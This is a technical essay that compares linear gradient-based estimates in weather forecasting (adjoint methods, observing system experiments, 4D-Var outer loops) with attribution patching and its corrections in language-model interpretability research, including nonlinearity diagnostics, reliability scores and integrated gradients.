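Gelaro and Zhu made a similar comparison with weather observations, using adjoint estimates and observing system experiments in NASA's GEOS-5 system. They ran the system for July 2005 and January 2006, leaving out one of eight sets of observations each time:

- microwave soundings from one, two or three satellites carrying the AMSU-A instrument (three experiments)
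- infrared soundings from the AIRS satellite instrument
- balloon soundings
- aircraft reports
- winds derived from satellite images
- ocean surface winds from the QuikSCAT satellite

They compared the resulting increase in 24-hour forecast error with adjoint estimates from the full system, which used the average of the gradients at both ends.

The adjoint and removal methods agreed well on the importance of most observation sets, both worldwide and outside the tropics. Satellite winds mattered more in the removal experiments, as did the three AMSU-A instruments together in the southern winter, when removing them sometimes doubled the forecast error in the Southern Hemisphere. Agreement was weaker in the tropics, where removing any of several sets raised the error by more than 50%. The adjoint shares must add up to 100%, so they could not all be that large. The relative importance of the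 sets was still similar under both methods, except for QuikSCAT.

The agreement in absolute size depends on how Gelaro and Zhu scaled the results. They expressed the adjoint estimates as percentages of the error reduction from all observations, but the removal results as percentages of the remaining forecast error. The reduction was only about 0.35 times the remaining error, so where the two percentages were equal, removing the observations added nearly three times as much error as the adjoint estimate of the error they prevented.

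Most of this extra error had built up in the background forecasts over earlier cycles. Gelaro and Zhu repeated the experiment for three of the sets with the background from the full system, so that only the latest analysis lacked the observations. The impact fell by a factor of three to five. On their original scale, this drop worsened the agreement for balloons and AMSU-A, but it roughly offsets the threefold difference if both results are expressed in units of error.

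The two methods also give different answers when observations overlap, even without any approximation error. Suppose a temperature forecast is 3 degrees too high and two sets of observations each lower it by 1 degree. The squared error falls from 9 to 1, and the endpoint average assigns each set half of this reduction, or 4. Removing one set leaves an error of 2 degrees, so the squared error rises from 1 to 4, an increase of 3. Using one set alone lowers the squared error from 9 to 4, a reduction of 5. All three numbers are exact, but they differ because the effects of the two sets interact. For this reason, Gelaro and colleagues call the estimated share of a single set somewhat ambiguous.

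An adjoint estimate measures what a set of observations contributes to one analysis when all the other sets are present, while a removal experiment measures how much worse the system performs when it runs without that set. A difference between the two results is approximation error only if both methods use the same background, observation weights and change.

Gelaro and Zhu also ran the adjoint on the reduced systems to see how the remaining observations compensated. For tropical observations in July 2005, removing satellite winds raised the balloons' share of the error reduction from 28% to 47%. Satellite winds had contributed 15%, so the balloons' share would have risen only to about 33% if every other contribution had stayed the same. Removing the balloons raised the share of satellite winds from 15% to more than 30%. The two sets can partly replace each other, and most of the balloons'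 benefit came from their wind measurements.

AIRS showed the opposite pattern. Its share was 19% in the full system and nearly doubled when AMSU-A was removed, but it became slightly harmful when satellite winds were removed. The assimilation system infers winds from temperature through a relationship that works better outside the tropics. Gelaro and Zhu suspect that these inferred winds made the forecast worse when there were too few direct wind measurements to correct them. Similarly, the heads outside GPT-2's name circuit helped while the circuit was intact and did harm without it. In both cases, a gradient computed on the intact system does not predict the reversal, but gradients recomputed after the removal can reveal it.

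## Measuring nonlinearity before trusting a gradient

A gradient alone doesn't show how far off a linear estimate will be, so researchers in both fields have looked for ways to tell when the estimate is likely to fail. Forecasters compare the effects of two opposite perturbations. Interpretability researchers have proposed a score based on the curvature at the base point. The two measures agree when the curvature is mild, but each misses errors that the other detects. In a neural network, both usually take more computation than patching the component exactly.

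### Equal and opposite perturbations

Forecasters can test for nonlinearity by running the tangent-linear model and the nonlinear model from the same perturbation and comparing the results, but a mismatch may come from simplifications in the tangent-linear model instead. Gilmour and colleagues cite an experiment by Buizza and Montani in which most of the difference came from linear processes that the tangent-linear model lacked.

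Their own measure, relative nonlinearity, is the mismatch between opposite perturbations described earlier, which needs only the nonlinear model. Write r₊ and r₋ for the two responses, which are the differences between the perturbed forecasts and the unperturbed one. Relative nonlinearity is the norm of their sum divided by their average norm:

Q = ‖r₊ + r₋‖ / [½(‖r₊‖ + ‖r₋‖)].

Q is 0 if the two responses are equal and opposite, and reaches its maximum of 2 if they point in the same direction. ECMWF's ensembles already contained pairs of opposite perturbations, so calculating Q required no extra forecasts. For ensembles without such pairs, Gilmour and colleagues suggest fitting a linear map to the members and using the map's errors to measure nonlinearity.

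Buizza's older test, which requires a value of at least 0.7, uses the anticorrelation of the two responses:

A = −(r₊·r₋) / (‖r₊‖‖r₋‖).

A divides by both norms, so it does not reflect magnitude. If one response is three times as long as the other and points in the opposite direction, A is 1, which would suggest perfect linearity, but Q is 1, which is half its maximum.

If the paired responses have equal norms, either measure can be calculated from the other, since Q = √(2(1 − A)). The older test therefore missed little in the European forecasts, where Gilmour and colleagues calculated that the norms of the paired responses differed after 48 hours by less than 5% of their sum.

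Anticorrelation, A, would miss much more in attribution patching, where the metric is a single number whose only direction is its sign, so A is 1 whenever the two responses have opposite signs. If one perturbation raised the logit difference by 0.1 and its opposite lowered it by 5, A would still be 1, while Q would be 1.92. A is informative only when the response is a vector, such as the full set of logits.

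When the measured quantity is a single number, Q is 2 whenever both perturbations move it in the same direction. Gilmour and colleagues used this to map nonlinearity in one 48-hour forecast. At each grid point, they counted the pairs in which both members raised or both lowered the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, ignoring changes of less than 10 metres. Strong nonlinearity was concentrated in a few areas, some of which coincided with low-pressure systems. Of the quantities they tried, the height of this pressure surface gave the most linear results and total energy the least linear. A value of Q applies only to the quantity used to calculate it, so a researcher checking a gradient should calculate Q from the same metric as the gradient.

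### Errors that an opposite pair misses

A low Q doesn't prove that the linear estimate is right. For the function x³ with the base point at 0, perturbations of 2 and −2 give responses of 8 and −8, so Q is 0 and A is 1. But the gradient at 0 is 0, so the linear estimate misses the whole effect. Gilmour and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example, and describe Q = 0 as necessary but not sufficient for linearity.

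Cubic and all other odd-order terms cancel in the sum, so Q can be 0 even when the gradient estimate is wrong. For example, if an attention head divides its attention evenly between two tokens, raising one token's score by 8 increases its weight by 0.50, and lowering the score by 8 reduces the weight by the same amount. Q is again 0, but the gradient estimate is a change of 2, four times the actual change.

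Half the difference between the responses would reveal these errors. It keeps the odd-order terms and removes the even-order ones, so it should equal the gradient estimate if the function is linear. Half the difference is 8 for the cubic, where the gradient estimate is 0, and 0.50 for the attention head, where the estimate is 2.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang proposed a measure that needs no finite perturbation. Their reliability score is the absolute curvature divided by twice the absolute first-order estimate:

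R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

This score is the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate. The denominator is the estimate rather than the exact effect because finding the exact effect would require running the patch, which the score is supposed to make unnecessary. The score is treated as infinite if the estimate is zero.

A researcher can calculate R without computing the full Hessian. After an ordinary backward pass, the researcher takes the product ∇M·δ and differentiates it with respect to the activation in another backward pass. The result is the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and its dot product with δ is the curvature.

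If the metric has no terms above second order, R is exactly the size of the error as a fraction of the estimate. Otherwise, Zhang and Wang's bound on the difference simplifies to

| |Δ − Δ̂|/|Δ̂| − R | ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / (6|Δ̂|),

where L₃ is again the limit on how quickly the Hessian changes along the patch. Estimating L₃ takes curvature measurements at several points, so a researcher who has calculated only R doesn't know how far to trust it.

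For a single-number metric that is quadratic along the patch, R and Q are closely related. Let c be half the curvature. The two responses are Δ̂ + c and −Δ̂ + c, so their sum is 2c. As long as |c| is at most |Δ̂|, their average size is |Δ̂|, which gives

Q = 2|c|/|Δ̂| = 2R.

Q is twice the reliability score R when R is at most 1. If |c| is larger than |Δ̂|, both responses have the same sign and Q stays at 2, while R continues to rise.

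In the earlier example, with a gradient of 2 and a second derivative of −1, perturbations of 0.8 and −0.8 produce responses of 1.28 and −1.92. These sum to −0.64 and their average size is 1.6, so Q = 0.64/1.6 = 0.4. The curvature term is also −0.64 and the first-order estimate is 1.6, so R = 0.64/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2, which matches the earlier 20% error.

The table adds a larger perturbation of the same function and three cases in which higher-order terms or a kink matter.

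| Function and patch | Estimate | Exact effect | Error as a multiple of the estimate | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − ½x², from 0 to 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2x − ½x², from 0 to 6 | 12 | −6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Attention weight, score from 0 to 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight, score from 6 to −2 | −0.020 | −0.878 | 44 | 4.0 | 1.99 |
| ReLU output, input from 2 to −4 | −6 | −2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

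Neither measure detects the error for the evenly divided head. Both clearly flag the saturated head, although R understates the error by a factor of 11. Only Q detects the problem with the ReLU, because one of its two perturbations crosses the kink, while R is zero because the ReLU has no curvature at the base point.

A high R also doesn't mean that a component matters. If the patch raised the saturated head's score from 6 to 14 instead of lowering it to −2, the attention weight would rise by only 0.0025. R would still be 4.0, because reversing δ changes neither the curvature nor the absolute value of the estimate.

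Zhang and Wang illustrate the score with the head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th. Its score was 1.32, high enough to prompt a closer look, though the actual error was 3.4 times the estimate.

### How well the score detects large errors

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. The rank correlation between score and relative error was 0.48. The AUC for detecting errors above 50% was 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.73. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50% (recall), but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large (precision).

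In a sample of 1,000 components, these figures would mean 400 flags, with 144 correct and 256 false alarms. About 18 of the 600 unflagged components would also have large errors. The chance of a large error is therefore about 16% overall and 3% below the threshold, so a low score is much more informative than a high one.

The reported AUC of 0.70 is surprisingly low given these results. AUC is the probability that a component with a large error has a higher score than one without. If the score only split components into flagged and unflagged, with random order within each group, the recall and precision above would imply an AUC of about 0.79. The AUC can be as low as 0.70 only if flagged components with large errors tend to have lower scores than the false alarms. If all the figures describe the same sample, a researcher who can check only some of the flagged components shouldn't simply start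 with the highest scores.

Zhang and Wang divided components into quartiles by the length of the perturbation and, separately, by the size of the exact effect. In the upper three quartiles of both divisions, the AUC was above 0.97 for every model they evaluated, which looks far better than the 0.70 figure. They do not reconcile the two results in their appendices.

The two results could both be right if most of the large relative errors were in the lowest quartile and the score worked badly there. That is plausible when the quartiles are divided by exact effect, because even a small absolute error is a large fraction of a tiny effect. Such errors would matter little for finding important components. But a researcher can't use this division in advance, because it requires the exact effects. The length of the perturbation is known in advance, but it isn't obvious why the shortest perturbations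 would have most of the large relative errors. The overall figure of 0.70 is the safer guide to how the score performs across a mixed set of components.

The proportion of flagged components is also inconsistent. In an appendix, the same threshold of 0.3 flagged 19.0% of Gemma-2-2B's components, 14.9% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's and just 7.0% of Pythia-410M's. One possible explanation is that the 40% comes from a sample that mixes heads with neurons, while the 7.0% comes mostly or entirely from heads. The median error was 35% for patches to neuron inputs and about 4% for heads, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably flag more than half of such neurons and few heads. A threshold chosen for one kind of component may therefore not suit another, so researchers would need to set it using exact patches on a sample of their own components.

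The score may be more useful for comparing parts of a network. On the name task in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found high scores concentrated in layers 11 to 15, where attribution patching also made its largest errors. They included only heads in the top quarter by exact effect, so this comparison also required exact patching first.

### What the diagnostics cost

Zhang and Wang report that adding the second-order term to attribution patching makes it take about three times as long. On Pythia-410M, the time per prompt rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. That ratio doesn't apply to scoring every component separately, because attribution patching estimates all components' effects from the same backward pass, while finding each component's own curvature takes a separate Hessian-vector product.

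Zhang and colleagues later timed these products against exact patches. On Qwen3-8B, 400 Hessian-vector products took 51.8 seconds, while 1,600 exact patches took 14.0 seconds, so one product took as long as about 15 patches. Part of the difference arose because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. At these speeds, scoring all 1,152 heads with one product each would take about two and a half minutes per prompt, while patching them all exactly would take 10 seconds.

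Their results for neurons are similar. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, computing the second-order term for 256 neurons took just under 19 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. Per neuron, the second-order term took 8 to 19 times as long as the exact patch.

A researcher could instead put the perturbations of all components into a single Hessian-vector product. The value this gives for component i is

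δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The first term is the curvature needed for the reliability score. The others are interactions between component i and every other component, which have no effect when only component i is patched. Zhang and colleagues divided the root sum of squares of these interactions by the component's own curvature. For Qwen3-8B on the name task, the median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152. A score calculated from one joint product would therefore mostly reflect interactions.

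Giving each perturbation a random sign and averaging over many products makes the interactions cancel on average, but the noise falls only with the square root of the number of products. With a ratio of 77, reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 products, five times as many as computing each head's curvature separately.

Averaging over prompts works better, because each head's curvature tends to be similar across prompts from the same task. Zhang and colleagues used eight random products on each of 50 prompts, and the results from the two halves of the prompts correlated at 0.95 to 0.97. These averages show which heads usually have high curvature on a task, but they don't reliably score a head on a particular prompt.

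The table compares what a researcher gets from each check on a single component, once the attribution patching run is complete.

| Check | Extra computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | One forward pass | The exact effect, and therefore the estimate's error |
| Opposite pair | Two forward passes | The same, plus the split between even-order and odd-order terms |
| Reliability score | One Hessian-vector product | An approximation to the relative error |

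For one component, running the exact patch is the check that takes the least compute, and it gives the error directly. An opposite pair includes that patch, since the run with +δ is the patched run. In forecasting, the ensemble already contains the pairs, but a network needs an extra run with −δ, so the test makes sense for a sample of components but not for a full sweep.

The reversed patch is also harder to justify in a network than in a forecast. Forecasters perturb the starting state to represent their uncertainty about it, and their estimate could be wrong in either direction. If the activation is a in the original run and a′ on the other prompt, adding δ gives a′, which the model produced. Subtracting δ gives 2a − a′, which may not resemble any activation the model produces. Q could then be high because the network behaves unusually under the reversed patch, even if the estimate for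 the real patch is good.

Testing an opposite pair of interventions on a sample can show what kind of correction might work. Half the sum of the two responses contains only even-order terms. If it is close to half the curvature, and half the difference between the responses is close to the gradient estimate, adding the second-order term should remove most of the error. If half the sum is near zero but the gradient estimate is still wrong, the error comes from odd-order terms, and a second-order correction will not help.

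## Correcting the estimate with more gradients or second derivatives

The exact effect equals the average slope of the metric over the patch. A researcher can therefore improve on a single gradient by averaging gradients from several points along the patch, or by using second derivatives to predict how the slope will change. On a smooth metric, both approaches converge on the exact effect as the steps get smaller. For a single component, however, both take more computation than running the patch, and the faster versions that handle all components together estimate a different quantity.

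### Gradients at several points

Integrated gradients is a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 for attributing a network's output to its inputs. Applied to a patch, it rests on the identity

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt.

To approximate the integral, a researcher sets the component to a + tδ for several values of t between 0 and 1, recomputes the later layers, and takes the gradient at each value. The estimate is the average of these gradients multiplied by δ. Using S values of t requires S forward and S backward passes.

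With few passes, the choice of t matters. If a researcher divides the patch into S equal steps and takes the gradient at the start of every step, or at the end of every step, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/S. With the gradient taken at the midpoints, it shrinks in proportion to 1/S². *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because they make the error shrink faster without extra computation.

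### Second derivatives

Zhang and Wang's correction adds half the curvature, ½ δ·Hδ, to the first-order estimate. It uses the same Hessian-vector product as their reliability score, so it takes one forward pass and two backward passes. If the patch is long, the curvature at the start may say little about the rest of the path, so Zhang and Wang also propose a multi-step version:

1. Divide the patch into K equal steps, s = δ/K.
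2. At the start of each step, compute the gradient gₖ and the Hessian-vector product Hₖs.
3. Add gₖ·s + ½ s·Hₖs to a running total.

The multi-step version takes K forward passes and 2K backward passes, and its error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), where L₃ again bounds how quickly the Hessian changes. Doubling the number of steps therefore divides this bound by four.

The midpoint rule converges at the same rate as the multi-step correction but has a smaller error. If the third derivative of the metric along the patch is a constant c, the multi-step correction with K steps leaves an error of c/(6K²), and the midpoint rule leaves c/(24K²), a quarter as much. The midpoint rule also needs only one backward pass per step instead of two. With the same number of backward passes, it can take twice as many steps, which makes its error 16 times smaller.

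The table shows these methods applied to the earlier example of a saturated attention head, where a patch lowers a key's score from 6 to −2 and its attention weight by 0.878.

| Method | Backward passes | Estimated change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 1 | −0.020 | 98% |
| One second-order correction | 2 | −0.098 | 89% |
| Four gradients, at the start of each step | 4 | −0.750 | 15% |
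| Four gradients, at the end of each step | 4 | −0.955 | 9% |
| Four gradients, at midpoints | 4 | −0.890 | 1.3% |
| Four second-order steps | 8 | −0.949 | 8% |
| Eight gradients, at midpoints | 8 | −0.882 | 0.4% |

A few well-placed gradients can therefore easily handle even a badly saturated softmax. The errors of the two four-step methods differ by a factor of about six instead of four because the third derivative isn't constant here.

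### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads. For each prompt, they took the five heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates, and divided the average by the range of the exact effects. The table shows some of their results. The greater-than task asks for an end year later than a given start year. The five-step correction and integrated gradients both used ten backward passes per head.

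| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
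| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

One correction reduced the error on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on the name task, where the correction overshot, as described earlier. Taking five steps prevented the overshoot, but the error was still only about four percentage points below that of plain attribution patching.

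Zhang and Wang report that five second-order steps significantly beat integrated gradients on two of nine tasks (names on GPT-2 and on Qwen) and tied on the other seven. This is surprising because a midpoint rule with ten gradients should do better than five second-order steps if the path is smooth. They don't state which integration rule they used. If they took gradients at the start or end of each step, a better rule might well have reversed the two small wins. In their follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues used Gauss–Legendre points, which are placed and weighted to make the rule exact for polynomials of the highest possible degree. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, four such points were as accurate as four or five second-order steps and took a little over half as long as four steps.

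The comparison on Pythia's name task is also less favourable to the multi-step correction than it sounds. Integrated gradients with ten gradients had an error of 17.3%, lower than the 18.0% for five steps of the correction. Zhang and Wang instead stress that five steps beat integrated gradients with 35 gradients (18.5%) using less than a third of the computation. But if the integral approaches the exact effect, its error shouldn't rise as the number of gradients goes from 10 to 35.

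### Why factual tasks resist correction

On factual recall, the multi-step method and integrated gradients both appear to have converged, but to something other than the measured effect. This suggests that the remaining errors aren't caused by the metric curving too sharply for these methods. If the part of the error that comes from taking finitely many steps falls with 1/K², where K is the number of steps, then the multi-step errors on Gemma-2-2B at one step (43.2%) and five steps (40.7%) imply a limit of about 40.6% as K grows. Integrated gradients, which samples the path differently, gave 40.6%. The same calculation for Qwen gives a limit of 31.9%, against 32.0% from integrated gradients. These limits are rough, because averages of absolute errors don't have to follow the formula.

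That shouldn't happen on a smooth path, because the integral of the gradient is the exact effect. A jump so narrow that both methods step over it could be the cause, but this seems unlikely because the two averages agree so closely. The jump would have to be narrower than about a tenth of the patch, and on some prompts a sampling point would land on it and produce a huge overestimate.

A mismatch between the interventions is more likely. As noted earlier, Zhang and Wang are inconsistent about which run is the base point, and their appendix describes integrating with all other activations held at their clean values. If they instead applied their exact patches to the corrupted run, the two calculations could measure different effects, and adding more steps would not make them agree. This is only a guess, since the appendix states that the integral and the measured effect are the same quantity,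 but such a mismatch would also explain the floor on Pythia's name task.

Correction can work on factual prompts. On the same kind of prompt, one correction cut the median error across all of Pythia-410M's heads from about 4% to 1%, so it fails mainly on the few most important heads. When Zhang and Wang swapped one landmark for another (for example, the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum) instead of inserting a random token, one correction removed 54% of the average error across GPT-2's heads and 59% across Pythia's. They didn't report the top-five error for these swaps.

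To test which explanation is right, a researcher can take one badly estimated head and increase the number of gradients until the integral stops changing. If the integral converges to a value that differs from the exact patching result, the two calculations aren't measuring the same intervention, or one of them has a numerical error.

### More computation than the exact patch

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so integrating each head's patch with ten gradients takes 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task and call it infeasible. By their count, the five-step correction also needs ten backward passes per head, yet they ran it on Llama. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes, which is about 30 times less computation than the integration if a backward pass takes as much computation as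 two forward passes. They must have run the exact patching too, because they needed its results to calculate the errors.

In the follow-up paper, both corrections took longer per neuron than exact patching. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B on the name task, Zhang and colleagues spent 74 seconds integrating the patches of 256 neurons with four gradients each, and 132 seconds correcting the same patches with four second-order steps. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 125 seconds.

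Zhang and Wang also describe a faster version, which computes a single Hessian-vector product for all components and so mixes each component's curvature with its interactions with all the others. Their timings for edges in GPT-2 Small seem to come from this version, since 5.8 seconds is far too short for separate products on 32,491 edges and 100 examples. Their accuracy results for circuits, however, come from computing a separate product for each edge. Those circuits scored better than ones from integrated gradients in five of six settings, but Zhang and Wang didn't compare them with circuits built from exact patches, which would have taken less computation.

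Correcting one component at a time is therefore mainly useful for diagnosis. It can show where along a patch the metric changes, which the exact effect alone doesn't reveal.

### Moving all components at once

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which reduces the compute needed for integrated gradients by sharing the forward and backward passes among all components. The method blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the whole model on each blend, and averages the gradients at every component. An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the average gradient at the receiving component's input. With five blends, computing the average gradients takes five forward and five backward passes, however many edges the model has.

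EAP-IG doesn't converge to the exact effect of patching one component, because it moves all the components together. In the earlier example with the metric xy, the gradient for x falls steadily from 1 to 0 as both components move, so x gets a score of −½ instead of its exact effect of −1. Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted runs gave the same score.

EAP-IG also departs from the integral because it multiplies the average gradient by the total difference in activation. This doesn't account for how activations in later layers usually follow curved paths at varying speeds as the input embeddings move in a straight line. The scores for a whole layer therefore may not add up to the change in the metric, even with infinitely many blends.

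In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG didn't consistently have a lower estimation error than plain attribution patching, and that the difference between the two was much smaller than the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects (above 0.8 on all six tasks). It ranked the full set of edges less accurately than attribution patching, but its top edges, up to the first 50, generally matched those from exact patching more closely.

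Hanna and colleagues also compared the circuits each method found by their faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when all edges outside the circuit take their corrupted values. EAP-IG matched or beat attribution patching on every task, with the largest gaps on matching verbs to their subjects and on naming the category a word belongs to. On the verb task, attribution patching missed a vital edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, and its circuits were useless until they contained about 1,000 edges.

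Much of the gain seems to come from taking gradients at a point other than the clean run. Averaging two gradients, one from each prompt, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. Using a gradient away from the clean run also allows the use of KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the clean run. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls KL divergence a sensible choice because researchers typically also use it to evaluate the resulting circuit.

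Implementations of EAP-IG use different integration rules. Hanna and colleagues' formula includes the clean prompt but not the fully corrupted one, while the formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the reverse. With five blends, the two averages differ by a fifth of the difference between the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts. That difference can be large when the model is confident on only one of the prompts. With KL divergence, one of the five passes in Hanna and colleagues' rule computes the gradient at the clean prompt, which is always zero.

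Another method blends activations instead of embeddings, one layer at a time. This avoids the curved paths, but it needs a separate set of passes for every layer, and components in the same layer still change together. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, compared the two methods by how much of the model's performance their circuits recovered. Blending embeddings scored higher in nine of eleven settings and lower in only one, so the extra computation rarely improved the circuits.

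### Variation between prompts

Additional gradients can reduce the linearisation error on a given prompt, but they can't make a component's importance more consistent across prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They found that the effects varied widely even between inputs from the same distribution, and that gradient approximations added further noise. They also compared circuits for the greater-than task while varying several choices at once, including the estimation method and the resampling of prompts. The circuits differed considerably, and no method consistently gave more stable circuits than the others.

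A researcher with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between more gradients per prompt and more prompts. Suppose there is enough computation for n gradients, the effect has a standard deviation of σ across prompts, and estimates from a single gradient have an average error of b. Using one gradient on each of n prompts gives a mean squared error of b² + σ²/n. Using five gradients on each of n/5 prompts gives 5σ²/n, assuming the extra gradients remove the bias completely. They therefore reduce the mean squared error only if |b| is greater than 2σ/√n. If σ is 1 and n is 100, the bias has to exceed 0.2. If n is 10,000, it only has to exceed 0.02, so the extra gradients are more useful in large studies, where averaging has already removed most of the variation between prompts.

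### Other paths

*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that straight paths waste gradient computations on flat regions. For one edge in the name task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. The paper's method builds a path that avoids such regions. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output under the corrupted activation. It averages the gradients along this path and multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. *IG2* (2024) had already used a similar gradient-built path to attribute predictions to inputs.

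If the output doesn't change over part of the patch, however, that part should contribute zero to the integral. In the earlier example of an S-shaped path, the exact effect is 5.9. Averaging the slope over only the middle three-fifths gives 9.1, while averaging it at the midpoints of five equal segments of the whole path gives 5.94. With a sensible integration rule, a few gradients are enough even though some are nearly zero.

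EAP-GP's formula also multiplies each gradient by the total difference. To compute a path integral on a curved path, it would have to multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point. Suppose the metric is x², and the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) first raises x and then y. The exact change is 1. The gradient with respect to x averages 1 over the first half of the path and equals 2 over the second half, so EAP-GP's formula gives 1.5. Every step also has a length of one, however far away the corrupted activation is, so the path isn't guaranteed to end there.

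EAP-GP is better understood as a way to rank edges. Zhang, Dong and colleagues report that its circuits were up to 17.7% more faithful than those of earlier gradient methods across six datasets. They also report that it recovered published circuits about as well as those methods, or better.

A more general objection to these methods is that the points along a path may be unnatural. An embedding halfway between "Mary" and "John" corresponds to no token, and the model never encountered it in training. Researchers in input attribution share this concern. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* keeps its paths close to the distribution of real inputs and reports better results on image models. Salek and Enguehard replace straight lines with paths that follow a geometry derived from the model.

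The objection is weak for a patch to a single component. The integral of a smooth metric's gradient along a path depends only on its endpoints, so strange behaviour in between cancels out if the researcher takes enough gradients to follow it. The patched state may itself be unnatural, but exact patching has the same problem.

The objection is much stronger against EAP-IG, because the way it divides the joint effect among components depends on the path. If real activations sit on plateaus with a sharp boundary between them, most of the gradient comes from blends near the boundary. The scores then mainly reflect which components matter on those blends, and different components may matter on the two prompts themselves.

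### Outer loops in data assimilation

Weather forecasters also take new gradients at updated states, but for a different purpose. In 4D-Var, the analysis increment that best fits the observations depends on a nonlinear forecast, so the assimilation system finds it by solving a series of linear problems:

1. Run the full nonlinear forecast from the current estimate of the starting state and compare it with the observations.
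2. Linearise around that forecast, and use the tangent-linear and adjoint models to find the increment that minimises the approximate misfit.
3. Add the increment to the starting state and return to the first step.

Each round is called an outer loop, and the minimisation within it is the inner loop. ECMWF went from three outer loops to four in 2019. Its inner loops use the simplified, lower-resolution models described earlier, and the comparison with observations uses the full forecast model.

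Repeating the linearisation can correct the error left by the previous one. Suppose the forecast is x², the observation is 4, and the first guess is x = 1. Linearising at 1 gives x = 2.5, which is higher than the solution, x = 2, because the slope of x² increases with x. The forecast at 2.5 is 6.25 instead of 4, and linearising again there gives 2.05. A third round gives 2.0006. The method can fail if the first guess is too far from the solution, but when it works, the last steps are small enough for the linear model to be accurate.

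Integrated gradients and the multi-step correction have no such feedback. Both ends of the patch are known in advance, the intermediate points are fixed, and the unknown is the change in the metric. An error at one step stays in the total because neither method compares the running estimate with the network's actual output. In data assimilation, the end state itself is unknown, so each nonlinear run shows how much misfit remains, and the next linearisation can reduce it. The same check on a patch would require running the network with the component fully patched, which already gives the exact effect.

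## Replacing the exact derivative with a more useful linear map

The derivative is the best linear map for predicting the effect of a very small change, but patches are usually large. Suppose a patch moves x from 0 to 3 in the function tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The function rises by 0.995, but its slope at 0 is 1, so the gradient estimate is 3. The straight line between the two endpoints has a slope of 0.33, which gives the right change for this patch and for the reverse patch, where the gradient estimate is −0.03 instead of −0.995. For a move from 0 to 0.1, however, the exact change is 0.0997, and the gradient estimate of 0.1 is much closer than the 0.033 that the endpoint slope gives.

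Calculating the endpoint slope requires the function's value at both ends, and the difference between those values is already the exact effect. A replacement linear map therefore saves computation only if researchers can find it once and apply it to many perturbations. To find one, they can change the derivative by a fixed rule or fit a linear map to a sample of finite perturbations. Weather forecasters have done both. The methods below for language models all change the derivative by a fixed rule.

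### Simplified physics in linear weather models

The simplest linear weather models are adiabatic, meaning they leave out physical processes such as turbulence, radiation and convection. According to ECMWF's newsletter, forecasters first added very simple schemes to remove the huge increments that an adiabatic model produced near the ground. Mahfouf developed more complex but still incomplete schemes in 1999. Later schemes describe most processes in almost as much detail as the forecast model, with slight simplifications and smoothing.

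In *L'implémentation opérationnelle au CEPMT de l'assimilation variationnelle quadri-dimensionnelle. Partie II*, Mahfouf and Rabier (2000) tested linear versions of turbulent mixing, mountain effects, rain, deep convection and long-wave radiation, using perturbations of finite size. The full set produced significantly better linear forecasts of surface wind and humidity than a simplified scheme for turbulent mixing alone.

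*Simplified physics, but is it simple?* (Janisková, 2020) compares linear forecasts of an analysis increment with the difference between nonlinear forecasts, for 24-hour changes in near-surface wind. The linear model with the full set of simplified physics matched the nonlinear difference better than the adiabatic linear model. The schemes ECMWF was using around 2016 also reduced the error in a set of twenty 12-hour runs.

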